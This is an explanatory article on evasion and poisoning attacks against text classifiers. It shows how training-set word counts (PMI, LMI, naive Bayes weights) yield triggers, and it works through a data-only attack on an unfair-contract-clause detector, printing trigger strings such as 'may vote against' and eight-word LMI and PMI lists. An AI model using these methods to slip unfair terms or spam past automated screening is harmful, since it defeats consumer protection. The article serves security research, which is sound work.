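# Training-set words as attack triggers, and what they mean for the confidentiality of training data

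## Classifiers, triggers and what an attacker may know

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list: spam or legitimate, positive or negative, fair or unfair. Someone who profits from a wrong label has a reason to look for wordings that produce one, and adversarial machine learning is the study of how they might do it. Many attacks require either a copy of the classifier or the chance to try inputs on it. An attacker who has neither, but has read the labelled examples the classifier learned from, can still guess which words will push the label one way or the other.

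Researchers have built detectors that flag clauses likely to be unfair to consumers in online platforms' terms of service, which most users accept unread. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, trained such a detector and then attacked it. One clause frees Pinterest from liability for damages that result from a "non-material breach" of a duty of care, and the detector correctly labels it unfair. Inserting "may vote against" before "non-material breach" changes the label to fair. The same three words flip the label of a clause that gives the English courts jurisdiction over claims about the service. The words are ordinary English, but they make both sentences nonsensical and have nothing to do with fairness. A company could insert them to help its terms pass automated screening.

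Xu and colleagues found that string with a search that requires access to the model's internals. They also tried words picked just by counting in the training data. Those did less damage, but enough for the team to warn of a "potential threat of training data leakage". Whether the warning is justified depends on exactly what the attacker has to know, and the usual vocabulary for describing that is messy.

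### From labelled text to a trained model

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) defines a classifier as a function that maps a list of features to one of K categories. A feature is any property of the input that the function uses. For text, one long-standing choice is the bag of words, a tally of the words in a document that ignores their order. Current language models work on sequences of tokens instead. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a single character, and a model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can handle.

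Developers choose a general form for the function, with many adjustable numbers called weights, and run a learning algorithm that changes the weights until the function's outputs match the labels in a training set as closely as possible. The clause detector's data came from CLAUDETTE, a public collection of 20,417 clauses from 100 contracts. Legal experts labelled each clause fair or unfair, with about nine fair clauses for every unfair one. Xu and colleagues used 40 of the contracts for training, 40 for development and 20 for testing. The weights stay fixed after training, and performance on the test set estimates how well the classifier will do on new text.

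Most developers now start with a model already trained on large amounts of unlabelled text and train it further on a smaller labelled set for their task, a step called fine-tuning. The clause detector is a fine-tuned version of LEGAL-BERT, a published language model for legal text, so it was trained on two sets of data, which matter to an attacker in different ways. The unlabelled text shaped how the model handles legal English in general, but it contained no verdicts on fairness. Any link between a particular word and the label "fair" must come from the labelled clauses, so "training data" here means those clauses. The finished detector is called the victim classifier when it is the target of an attack.

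### Found triggers and planted triggers

A trigger is a short string of words or tokens that an attacker adds to an input to change the label a classifier assigns. Some attacks look for a string that works on one chosen input. A universal trigger is meant to work on any input of a class, such as every unfair clause. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) cites the string "zoning tapping fiennes", which makes a sentiment classifier label negative reviews as positive.

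"Universal" describes what a trigger is meant to do. The usual measure of how well it works is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wants, and this can fall well below 100%. Universal triggers are still worrying because, as Xu and colleagues point out, whoever builds one can give it to anyone, and that person needs no access to the victim classifier when using it. All the difficulty is in building the trigger, so the question to ask about any such attack is what its builder needed to have.

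The word "trigger" is also used for a different kind of attack, called poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker changes an input without changing the model. Poisoning happens during training, typically when the attacker inserts or alters training examples. In the best-known text example, Wallace and colleagues added 50 poison examples to the training set of a sentiment classifier, which then frequently labelled inputs containing the phrase "James Bond" as positive. The poison examples did not contain the phrase, so searching the training set for it would not have exposed them.

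A poisoner has to alter the training set, while someone looking for an existing trigger needs at most to read it. The poisoner can choose a phrase that people will type of their own accord, whereas someone who only reads the data has to use words that already work as triggers and find a way to get them into the input. Screening a training set for suspicious additions may catch a poisoner, but it won't catch triggers that arise from how people wrote and labelled genuine examples, as the strings that flip the contract clauses did.

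### Four things an attacker may know

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, break the attacker's knowledge of a classifier into four components. An earlier paper, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), has much the same list. Applied to the clause detector, the components are:

- the training data, meaning the labelled clauses;
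- the features, meaning the way a clause becomes input for the model, which here comes down to the tokens and the vocabulary;
- the learning algorithm, here the fine-tuning of LEGAL-BERT, together with the quantity that training minimises;
- the trained weights.

Biggio and Roli write these as a tuple, (D, X, f, w), and put a hat over any component that the attacker can only approximate. An attacker with perfect knowledge has all four. In their typical case of limited knowledge, written (D̂, X, f, ŵ), the attacker knows the features and the kind of algorithm but not the data or the weights, and collects similar data elsewhere as a substitute. A data-only attack is nearly the reverse, because the attacker builds it from knowledge of the real D, without access to the victim classifier, and may have to guess at everything else.

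Having the training data can help an attacker obtain some of the other components. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, note that some features are defined directly from the training examples, such as those based on low-frequency words, which an outsider without the examples could not list. An attacker can also use the data to train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim model on which to develop and test triggers. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes an attacker who knows the training data because they are public, does not know the learning algorithm, and trains a substitute on the available data.

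Miller and colleagues list five things an attacker may know: the feature space, the type of classifier, the learning algorithm, its settings and the training set. The list omits the weights, yet they credit an attacker who knows all five with perfect knowledge of the classifier, presumably because such an attacker could repeat the training. For a neural network, the copy would be close but not exact, since training involves random choices. Even so, someone worried about a model's security might reasonably worry about its training data.

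Attackers can also know more or less about the training data. In the early attacks on spam filters, which Biggio and Roli date to 2004, spammers padded their messages with "good" words, ones that are common in legitimate mail. Miller and colleagues observe that such attacks assumed only some knowledge of which words were good and which were bad, and spammers could get that without the filter's training set. Biggio and Roli say that even a so-called zero-knowledge attacker has some idea of D. If a network tells animals apart, for example, the attacker can be sure that it learned from pictures of those animals.

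Two other things matter besides the four components, though neither is knowledge in quite the same sense. The first is query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the labels or scores that come back. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, treats query access as a separate dimension from the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data. Its example of an attacker without query access is a malware author who must get past a victim's detection system but can't try anything on it first. A data-only attacker also lacks query access, but has unusually good data to compensate. The second is leverage, Suciu and colleagues' term for which features the attacker can change. A company lawyer can put nearly any word into a clause, but the clause must still have its intended legal effect.

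### Why "black-box" does not settle the question

Researchers usually reduce what an attacker may know to two or three labels. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the system, black-box attacks assume little or none, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues define the terms this way in the NIST taxonomy, where full knowledge includes the training data, the architecture (the model's general form) and the training settings. A black-box attacker may have query access but otherwise knows almost nothing. However, they describe white-box evasion as full knowledge of the architecture and parameters, without mentioning the data. Their examples of gray-box attackers include one who has the model and its parameters but lacks the training data, and none who has the data without the model.

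Other authors draw the lines elsewhere. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, an early survey of security and privacy in machine learning, call an attack white-box if the attacker has some information about the model or its original training data. Later in the same survey they tabulate published attacks, and several of the black-box entries have access to the training data. An attacker who holds the whole training set and nothing else can therefore land in any of the three boxes:

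| Scheme | Label for an attacker with only the training data |
|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, definition | White-box, since information about the data is enough |
| Papernot and colleagues, table of attacks | Black-box with access to training data |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Gray-box, since the knowledge is neither full nor minimal |
| Xu and colleagues | Black-box, since only architecture and parameters count |

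The last row matters most for the contract clauses. Xu and colleagues include the training data in their description of white-box access. They describe black-box attacks as assuming no knowledge of the architecture and parameters, and do not mention the training data. Their word-counting attack is therefore black-box by their definition but not by NIST's. A reader who saw it labelled "black-box" could easily assume that it needs no prior knowledge, although its builder had read every labelled clause in the training set.

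Suciu and colleagues criticized this problem in 2018, citing two black-box attackers from earlier papers. One knew the full feature representation, while the other had only the raw data. They proposed replacing the single scale with separate questions about features, algorithm, instances (the training examples) and leverage, and the NIST taxonomy cites their framework for classifying gray-box attacks. For instances, researchers would state whether the attacker knows all or part of the training set, and whether the known part is enough to train a robust classifier. For attacks on text, it is safest to state exactly what the attacker has. Full model access means that the attacker has the architecture and the weights, and can use them to compute how the output responds to small changes in the input. Query access and data-only attacks, described above, do not imply each other.

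### Leaks to the attacker and leaks through the model

"Leakage" has a similar problem. When Xu and colleagues warn of training data leakage, they mean that the data reach an attacker, who then uses them to build triggers. The attacker may get the data through theft or carelessness, or because the owner published them, as happened with CLAUDETTE. The model plays no part in this kind of leak. Papernot and colleagues leave the protection of data during training out of their survey because they class it as a "traditional access control problem", a matter of who can get into the systems that store the files.

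Most writing on privacy in machine learning concerns the opposite direction, where information leaks out of the trained system. This is what Vassilev and colleagues mean by the leakage of restricted information. An attacker may, for instance, use a model's responses to work out whether a certain record was in the training set (membership inference) or to reconstruct the content of the records. Vassilev and colleagues warn in their taxonomy that a model can remain open to such attacks even if its developers kept the data confidential throughout training.

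A leak through the model can also lead to a leak to the attacker. Someone who extracts training examples from a model can then count the words in them, and Suya and colleagues suggest that methods for recovering data from models could similarly strengthen attacks on image classifiers. But the two leaks cause different harms. A leak through the model harms the people or firms whose records are exposed, even if no one ever attacks the classifier. A leak to the attacker, in the sense of the 2022 warning, threatens the reliability of the labels, and could do so even when the data contain nothing private, such as contract terms that were already on public websites.

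Machine-learning researchers also use "leak" to describe test examples slipping into the training set, or the two sets being too closely related, which makes the measured accuracy too high. Xu and colleagues guard against this kind of "information leak" by splitting their collection by whole contracts, so that sentences from one document cannot end up in both sets. Such a leak does not disclose data to anyone.

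## How words become tied to a label, and why adding them changes the verdict

Nearly every labelled collection of text contains words that appear more often with one label than with another. Some of these words are good evidence for the label. Others are artifacts, words that tend to appear with the label in the training set but do not make it correct. A classifier trained on the collection will usually give weight to both kinds, and anyone who has the collection can find them by counting how often each word appears with each label. Much of what researchers know about artifacts comes from natural language inference, a task unrelated to contracts.

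### Habits, sources and unequal classes

In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, has about 550,000 such pairs. Crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses for it, one per label.

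Since the label describes a relation between two sentences, the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this by training fastText, a simple classifier that uses words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses without the premises. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check with a neural model on ten datasets. The model did better than the most common label on six of them and scored 69.0% on SNLI. Researchers still use the check. *Product-of-Experts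 Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a version built on ELECTRA, a pretrained language model.

The clues came from how the workers wrote. Someone who has to contradict a caption about people doing something can write that the people are asleep, or that nobody is there. Of the ten words Poliak and colleagues list as most typical of contradictions, three refer to sleeping and four are words like "no" and "empty". In their count, "Sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, and "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues found that for entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument". For a neutral hypothesis, they often added a cause or a purpose, so "because" became a sign of neutrality.

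The instructions may have encouraged this. SNLI's guidelines gave workers a sample premise about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as a sentence it entails. Both "animal" and "outdoors" ended up among the words most closely tied to entailment. The premises were photo captions, and people often photograph their dogs, which is probably why "cat" became a sign of contradiction.

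These patterns don't make any single example wrong. A sleeping man isn't playing football, for instance. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the problem is in the mix of examples, so checking labels one at a time won't reveal it. Artifacts need not be words. In SNLI, neutral hypotheses tend to be long and entailed ones short. In another of the ten datasets, Poliak and colleagues suspect that their model picked up on bad grammar, because the procedure that produced the false sentences often made them ungrammatical.

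Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, found similar annotator habits in FEVER, a collection of claims that a program must check against written evidence. Annotators had produced false claims by altering true ones, and negation was an easy way to do it. In the training set, 83% of occurrences of "did not" were in claims that the evidence refutes. A model that never saw the evidence reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the most common label.

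The effect is much weaker when people did not write the text specifically for a dataset. *AmbiFC* (2021) takes its claims from questions that people asked for their own reasons. A claim-only model scored 62.2% on it, barely above the 60.5% from always choosing the most common label. *FaVIQ* (2021), which also starts from real questions, reports much weaker ties between words and labels than in FEVER. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), another fact-checking dataset, the gap between a claim-only model and always choosing the most common label is two percentage points.

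The contract clauses in the CLAUDETTE collection are closer to these later datasets than to SNLI. Companies wrote the clauses for their own purposes and legal experts only labelled them, so the annotators' writing habits cannot have affected the wording. But the collection covers just 100 contracts, and each company has its own favourite phrases, home city and product. If one company names Berlin in a few clauses that all happen to be fair, "berlin" becomes a sign of fairness in the data.

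The nine-to-one majority of fair clauses makes such accidents common. Suppose a word unrelated to fairness occurs in five clauses. If those clauses are independent draws, the chance that all five are fair is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With classes of equal size, it would be 3%. When one class is much larger, many rare words therefore appear only in that class, even though they are unrelated to its label.

### Telling an artifact from real evidence

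The artifacts so far have been easy to recognise, because words like "cat" and "berlin" obviously should not decide a label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that if the aim is a machine that understands language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. People build meaning by combining words, and with negation, sarcasm or quotation, almost any word can appear in a text with either label. In an ideal dataset, knowing that a text contains a given word would not help to predict its label.

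They also use a simple model to show why real datasets drift from this ideal. Suppose a word appears equally often in the positive and negative texts in a pool. A collector draws examples from the pool and, whenever a negative text contains the word, rejects it with probability r and draws again. The collector keeps only a fraction 1 − r of those negatives, so the positive share among texts containing the word rises from one half to 1/(2 − r). A mild bias of r = 0.1 gives 52.6%.

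Collecting more texts in the same way leaves the share at 52.6% but makes its gap from 50% easier to detect. With 100 texts containing the word, the expected gap is about half a standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. With 10,000, it is more than five standard errors. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome is similar, not that people literally work like this. If they are right, a bigger training set gives whoever holds it a longer and more reliable list of words.

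The word "amazing" is a hard case. People mostly use it about films they liked, so a classifier that counts it in a film's favour has learned something true about reviews. But if someone adds "amazing" to the end of a bad review, such as "The plot drags and the acting is wooden", a reader would still call the review negative, because the word is evidence only when the reviewer applies it to the film. A bag-of-words classifier gives it the same weight in either case.

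Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that Gardner and colleagues group very different correlations together. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Eisenstein builds a toy grammar in which reviewers happen to like pizza and dislike sushi. A parameter α sets how strongly food and sentiment are correlated, and the share of pizza reviews that are positive is (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.4, 70% of pizza reviews are positive, even though the name of the dish never affects the sentiment of a sentence.

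The grammar also produces correlations when nobody is biased in the ordinary sense. Unless writers use negation exactly half the time in both positive and negative reviews, some word will correlate with a label. Eisenstein concludes that counting can't separate harmful correlations from harmless ones, and that doing so requires knowledge of the subject.

A more exact way to draw the line comes from Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*. They ask two questions about a word and the correct label of a text:

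- How likely is the label to change if some other fitting word takes this one's place? They call this the probability of necessity.
- How likely is the label to become the one in question if you add the word to a text that lacks it and has a different label? This is the probability of sufficiency.

The title "Titanic" scores zero for both necessity and sufficiency in determining a review's sentiment, even if it appears alongside praise in the data. The word "not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient. A phrase such as "the movie is brilliant" comes close to being sufficient, since adding it to a neutral review probably makes the review positive. Under the strictest definition Joshi and colleagues give, a word counts as genuine evidence only if it is sufficient in every context, and they admit that almost nothing in language would meet this standard.

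Sufficiency is the more useful of the two for someone who attacks by adding words. If an addition really changes what the text means, the classifier's new label is correct. An attack needs an addition that changes the classifier's verdict without changing the correct label. A stray "amazing" can do that as well as "Titanic" can, so real features of a class can also serve as triggers. Unlike a researcher, the attacker doesn't need to sort the list into artifacts and evidence.

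The difference does affect how useful the training set is to an attacker, though. Any English speaker can guess that "amazing" helps a review, but hardly anyone would guess that "cat" points to a contradiction or "berlin" to a fair clause. An attacker without the data can use the first kind of word but will miss most of the second, so a leak helps the attacker most when the classifier depends on artifacts.

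*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) argues that balancing the examples to remove these correlations will leave some in place if done too little and discard meaningful signal if done too much. Gururangan and colleagues give an example of how removing a correlation can create a new one. If you delete every contradiction that contains "no", the remaining uses of "no" are mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, so the word becomes an artifact that predicts those labels instead.

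### Ranking words by PMI and LMI

To find candidate words, an attacker needs a measure of how strongly each word goes with a label. The usual starting point is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w,l) = log[p(w,l) / (p(w)p(l))]

Here p(w,l) is the share of all texts that contain word w and have label l, p(w) is the share that contain w, and p(l) is the share that have label l. If the word and the label were unrelated, p(w,l) would equal p(w)p(l) and the PMI would be zero. A positive PMI means that they occur together more often than they would by chance.

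An invented corpus of 10,000 contract clauses, 9,000 of them fair, shows how this works. "Information" is in 1,000 clauses, of which 970 are fair. "Berlin" is in 5, all of them fair. With natural logarithms:

- for "information", PMI = log[0.097 / (0.1 × 0.9)] = 0.075;
- for "berlin", PMI = log[0.0005 / (0.0005 × 0.9)] = 0.105.

PMI thus ranks "berlin" higher, based on five clauses. A word found only in fair clauses always gets the maximum score, log(1/0.9) or 0.105, whether it occurs once or a thousand times. In a corpus with a large majority class, thousands of words may tie for first place this way, most of them by luck. Gardner and colleagues note that a strict PMI ranking puts words that occur only once at the top, and that researchers have had to patch the method with arbitrary cut-offs. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the counts before computing PMI, which keeps rare words from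 ranking high.

Local mutual information, or LMI, builds the correction into the formula. Schuster and colleagues used it on FEVER to find phrases that are both frequent and closely tied to a label:

LMI(w,l) = p(w,l) × PMI(w,l)

This gives 0.097 × 0.075, or 0.0073, for "information" and 0.0005 × 0.105, or 0.00005, for "berlin". "Information" now leads by a factor of more than 100. Schuster and colleagues count occurrences of phrases where the example counts clauses, but the principle is the same. Because the classes in their contract data are so unequal in size, Xu and colleagues chose LMI to avoid picking up very sparse tokens.

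A significance test gives the same result as LMI here. Gardner and colleagues compare the share of a word's occurrences that have the label with the share expected by chance, and divide the difference by its standard error. Of the occurrences of "information", 97% are labelled fair, compared with 90% expected by chance, a difference of 7.4 standard errors. For "berlin" the difference is 0.7 standard errors, which is too small to be evidence that the word is tied to the label.

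LMI, however, can score common words too highly. Suppose "the" is in 9,000 of the invented clauses and 8,150 of those are fair, when chance would give 8,100. Its PMI is a negligible 0.006, but multiplying this by 0.815 gives an LMI of 0.0050, about two thirds of the score for "information". Similarly, in FEVER, "to be" ranks above "unable to" among the phrases tied to refuted claims, though only 50% of its occurrences are in such claims, against 88% for "unable to". A high LMI therefore shows that the corpus contains plenty of evidence for a tie, but not how far one added word will move a classifier.

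### From counts to a verdict

How far a word moves the classifier depends on the learning algorithm, and the easiest one to follow is naive Bayes, long a popular choice for spam filters. A naive Bayes filter estimates how likely each word is in each class and then treats the words as independent pieces of evidence, which is the naive part. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), write the filter as a sum of logarithms. For contract clauses the sum would be:

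score = log[p(fair)/p(unfair)] + the sum, over the words in the clause, of log[p(w|fair)/p(w|unfair)]

A positive score gives the label "fair" and a negative one "unfair", unless the operator moves the threshold. Each word has a fixed weight, log[p(w|fair)/p(w|unfair)], where p(w|fair) is the share of fair clauses that contain the word. This weight equals the word's PMI with "fair" minus its PMI with "unfair". For example, "information" appears in 970 of 9,000 fair clauses and 30 of 1,000 unfair ones, so its weight is log(0.1078/0.03) = 1.28, which is also the difference between its PMIs, 0.075 − (−1.204).

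For a clause with a score of −6, the filter estimates the odds that it is unfair at about 400 to one. If an attacker adds five different words, each with a weight of 1.28, the score rises by 6.4 to 0.4, and the label changes to "fair". (Some versions of the filter also include a small term for every word that a clause lacks, which this sum ignores.) Every word that made the clause look unfair is still there and still lowers the score. The filter cannot detect that the added words are unrelated to the rest, because it scores each word separately and adds up the results.

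Rare words complicate this calculation. "Berlin" never occurs in an unfair clause, so computing its weight would require dividing by zero. Designers avoid this by smoothing, which means adding a small number to each count before computing the shares. With add-one smoothing, "berlin" appears in 6 of 9,002 fair clauses and 1 of 1,002 unfair ones, as if each class had one extra clause with the word and one without it. Its weight is then −0.40. The word at the top of the PMI ranking now makes a clause look less fair, because the added clause containing it is a much larger share of the small unfair class than of the large fair one.

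| Word | Clauses with the word | Of these, fair | Weight, no smoothing | Weight, adding 1 | Weight, adding 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "information" | 1,000 | 970 | 1.28 | 1.25 | 1.28 |
| "the" | 9,000 | 8,150 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| "berlin" | 5 | 5 | infinite | −0.40 | 1.73 |

The last column uses a smoothing value of 0.1, which worked best for Lowd and Meek's own filter. With this value, "berlin" is a stronger sign of fairness than "information". So an attacker who has the data but doesn't know the smoothing value can't be sure which way a rare word will push the verdict. For a common word, the value hardly matters. This is a good practical reason to rank words by LMI and then drop the ones, like "the", that lean only slightly toward one label.

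Training a naive Bayes filter consists only of this counting. Nothing in it is random, so two people who start with the same data and settings will get identical weights. Lowd and Meek make the same point about spam filters, noting that an attacker with "the exact training data and configuration" could discover the exact weights. Keeping this kind of filter secret therefore achieves nothing once an attacker has the training set and settings.

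### Good words in spam

Lowd and Meek worked out how many "good", legitimate-looking words a spammer would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through a filter. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on roughly half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. A maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights, but it chooses them jointly to separate the two classes as well as possible. They set both filters to wrongly block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that they attributed partly to users' labelling mistakes.

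Lowd and Meek's passive attacker can't test anything on the filter and doesn't have its training data. The crudest method, adding random words from a dictionary, backfires because spammers were already padding their messages with random words and the filters had learned to treat such words as a sign of spam. A better method uses words that are common in ordinary English, taken from collections such as Reuters news stories or old Usenet posts. The best method ranks each word by how much more frequent it is in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam. This ratio closely resembles a naive Bayes weight, except that the attacker computes it from stand-in data. Lowd and Meek left out words that never occurred in the spam archive, which are the counterpart of "berlin".

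Their active attacker can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker starts with a legitimate message and a spam message and changes one word at a time until two nearly identical messages remain, one barely classified as legitimate and the other barely classified as spam. The attacker then adds dictionary words to the barely spam message, one at a time. A word is good if adding it makes the filter classify the message as legitimate. A longer version also finds the strongest good words by adding spam-like words as counterweights and checking which good words still get the message past the filter.

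| How the attacker picks words | Test messages | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | 0 | no number helps | no number helps |
| Frequent in ordinary English | 0 | 898 to 1,920 | 845 to 2,110 |
| Frequent in English relative to spam | 0 | 112 to 257 | 149 to 735 |
| First good words found by testing | about 3,100 and 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
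| Strongest good words found by testing | about 62,000 and 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The ranges in the table come from the choice of English collection. The collection that worked best against one filter worked worst against the other, so an attacker without test messages could not have known which to use. The figures for the passive attacks are extrapolations from the average weight of the words on each list, and some exceed the length of the list.

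The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, letting through 31% less spam while wrongly blocking the same share of legitimate mail. But it was also far easier to beat for an attacker who could test words, because it gave some features very large weights. Adding only its most legitimate-looking feature could move a typical blocked message 63% of the way to being let through, compared with 13% for the naive Bayes filter.

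Nobody in this experiment attacked with the real training set, but we can roughly estimate how much it would have helped. Against naive Bayes, an attacker with the data and the settings would know the exact weights, and so should need no more than the 29 words that took about 62,000 test messages to find. The attacker would need at least eight words, since no feature had more than 13% of the necessary weight. The best list built from public substitutes for the training data needed 112 words. Having the real data would therefore cut the number of added words to about a quarter of that or less, and the attacker would not have to send any test messages.

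Leaked training data gives an attacker a considerable advantage, but the attack already worked without it. In 2004, a spammer could reverse half of the filter's correct verdicts using 1987 newswire and a public spam archive. A leak would matter more for a classifier whose subject has no similar public data to use instead.

The training data would help an attacker less directly against the maximum entropy filter. Each of the filter's weights depends on all the others, so the attacker couldn't get them from a table of counts and would have to train a copy. The copy should match the original if it is trained with the same data and settings, because this kind of training problem has a single best solution.

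### Why neural networks follow the counts only roughly

The clause detector is a neural network, so its training data doesn't map directly onto its weights. A network like BERT, the general-purpose language model whose design LEGAL-BERT follows, has no single weight for "information". The word's effect depends on the words around it, so a string that changes the verdict on one clause may have no effect on another. Before fine-tuning, the network has also learned associations from unlabelled text, and these can't be found by counting words in the labelled clauses.

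Chance also plays a part. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same MultiNLI data. The 100 models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. But their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, where a model has to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

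The training runs for the 100 models differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the models as falling into two groups, one that used syntax and one with a strategy "akin to bag-of-words". Word-counting attacks ought to work better on the second group, though these experiments did not test that. Someone who has the training data can't tell from it which kind of model the owner has.

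Even ordinary accuracy can vary more than in those MultiNLI figures. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase task. Test-set error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger.

Still, the counts are a useful guide to what a network has learned. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021) compares the words with the highest LMI in a training set with the words that contribute most to a trained network's predictions. It finds that networks rely heavily on the high-LMI words and usually neglect rarer, more informative features. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples their premise-blind classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of the three full models they tried scored 93.4%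 on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Some of the first group may just be easy examples, but a gap of 20 points suggests that the model was using the same clues as the classifier.

Gardner and colleagues took the 50 words with the strongest statistical tie to each label and the 50 with the weakest, and fed each word alone to networks fine-tuned on the relevant data. Many of the strongly tied words were ordinary ones such as "for", "to" and "near", which are only slightly associated with a label but occur very often. On SNLI, compared with the weakly tied words, the strongly tied ones raised the network's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an inference dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

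These shifts are in the direction the counts predict, but most are too small to change a confident verdict. A one-word input is also very unnatural, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, and a network may treat the same word differently within a real sentence.

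## An attack built by counting words in contracts

Xu and colleagues inserted words chosen by counting into whole contract clauses, which is a more realistic test than feeding a network one word at a time. They base their warning about leaked training data on this experiment.

### Who gains if an unfair clause passes

Under EU Directive 93/13, a term in a consumer contract is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. Such a term does not bind the consumer. Few consumers go to court, though, so every member state also lets some body, such as a consumer organisation, challenge unfair terms on everyone's behalf. Lippi, Palka and colleagues (2018), in *CLAUDETTE*, observe that these bodies have the authority to act but may lack the resources. The paper's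 detector automates the search for clauses that may be unfair, so that a lawyer needs to read only the clauses it flags.

A company has a reason to cheat the detector, because a lawyer will probably never look at a clause it passes as fair. Xu and colleagues call this attack "fairwashing". They also built triggers that make fair clauses look unfair. They don't say who would want those, but one use would be to hide the real problems among false alarms.

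### The contracts and the victim

Lippi and colleagues labelled the first 50 contracts, and Ruggeri, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *Memory networks for consumer protection*, doubled the number to 100, from companies such as Airbnb, Netflix and TikTok. The original annotators looked for eight types of clause:

- jurisdiction (which courts hear disputes);
- choice of law;
- limits on the company's liability;
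- the company's right to end the contract on its own;
- its right to change the terms on its own;
- its right to remove the user's content;
- compulsory arbitration;
- acceptance of the contract merely by using the service.

The annotators graded each of these clauses as clearly fair, potentially unfair or clearly unfair, and the two-label version of the data merges the last two grades. For some types of clause, the grade was automatic. For example, the annotators marked every clause that lets the company change its terms as at least potentially unfair, because the EU's Court of Justice had not yet ruled on the question. A sentence with no potentially or clearly unfair clause counts as fair, whatever it is about. The "fair" class therefore consists mostly of other contract text, such as prices, instructions and definitions, which affects which words counting finds.

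The labels seem reliable. Two experts separately labelled ten further contracts, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.871 (1 is perfect agreement).

Xu and colleagues split the 100 contracts at random into a training set of 8,354 clauses, a development set of 8,279 and a test set of 3,784. Between 10.5% and 10.9% of the clauses in each set are unfair, which is roughly 880 in the training set and 405 in the test set. One percentage point in the results below is therefore about four unfair test clauses.

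They fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT for five passes through the training clauses and used the development clauses to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop. The usual score for such a detector is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged clauses that are unfair) with recall (the share of unfair clauses that it flags). The victim's F1 was 80.1% for unfair clauses and 97.7% for fair ones.

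### From counts to a string of eight words

Earlier work gave some reason to expect that counting words would work on contracts, because much of what makes a clause look unfair is in its vocabulary. Lippi and colleagues compared several kinds of detector on the first 50 contracts. A set of eight linear classifiers that used counts of words, word pairs and parts of speech reached an F1 of 78%, while two kinds of neural network trained from scratch reached 72% and 70%.

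The data-only attack has four steps:

1. For each word in the training clauses, compute its LMI with the label "fair".
2. Sort the words by this score and keep the top eight.
3. Insert the eight words as one string into every unfair clause in the test set.
4. Run the victim on the altered clauses and record how many it still labels unfair.

Only the last step involves the victim, and it is there to measure the damage. A real attacker would stop after the third. Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure with PMI in place of LMI, and tried both strings at different positions in the clause. The two rankings produced these words:

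- LMI: "information", "payment", "must", "provide", "person", "license", "rights", "please";
- PMI: "berlin", "attribution", "addressing", "android", "sources", "organiser", "pc", "unreasonable".

For example, one clause in the collection lets ByteDance, TikTok's owner, close a user's account. With the LMI string inserted in the middle, part of the clause would read "ByteDance may information payment must provide person license rights please terminate your account".

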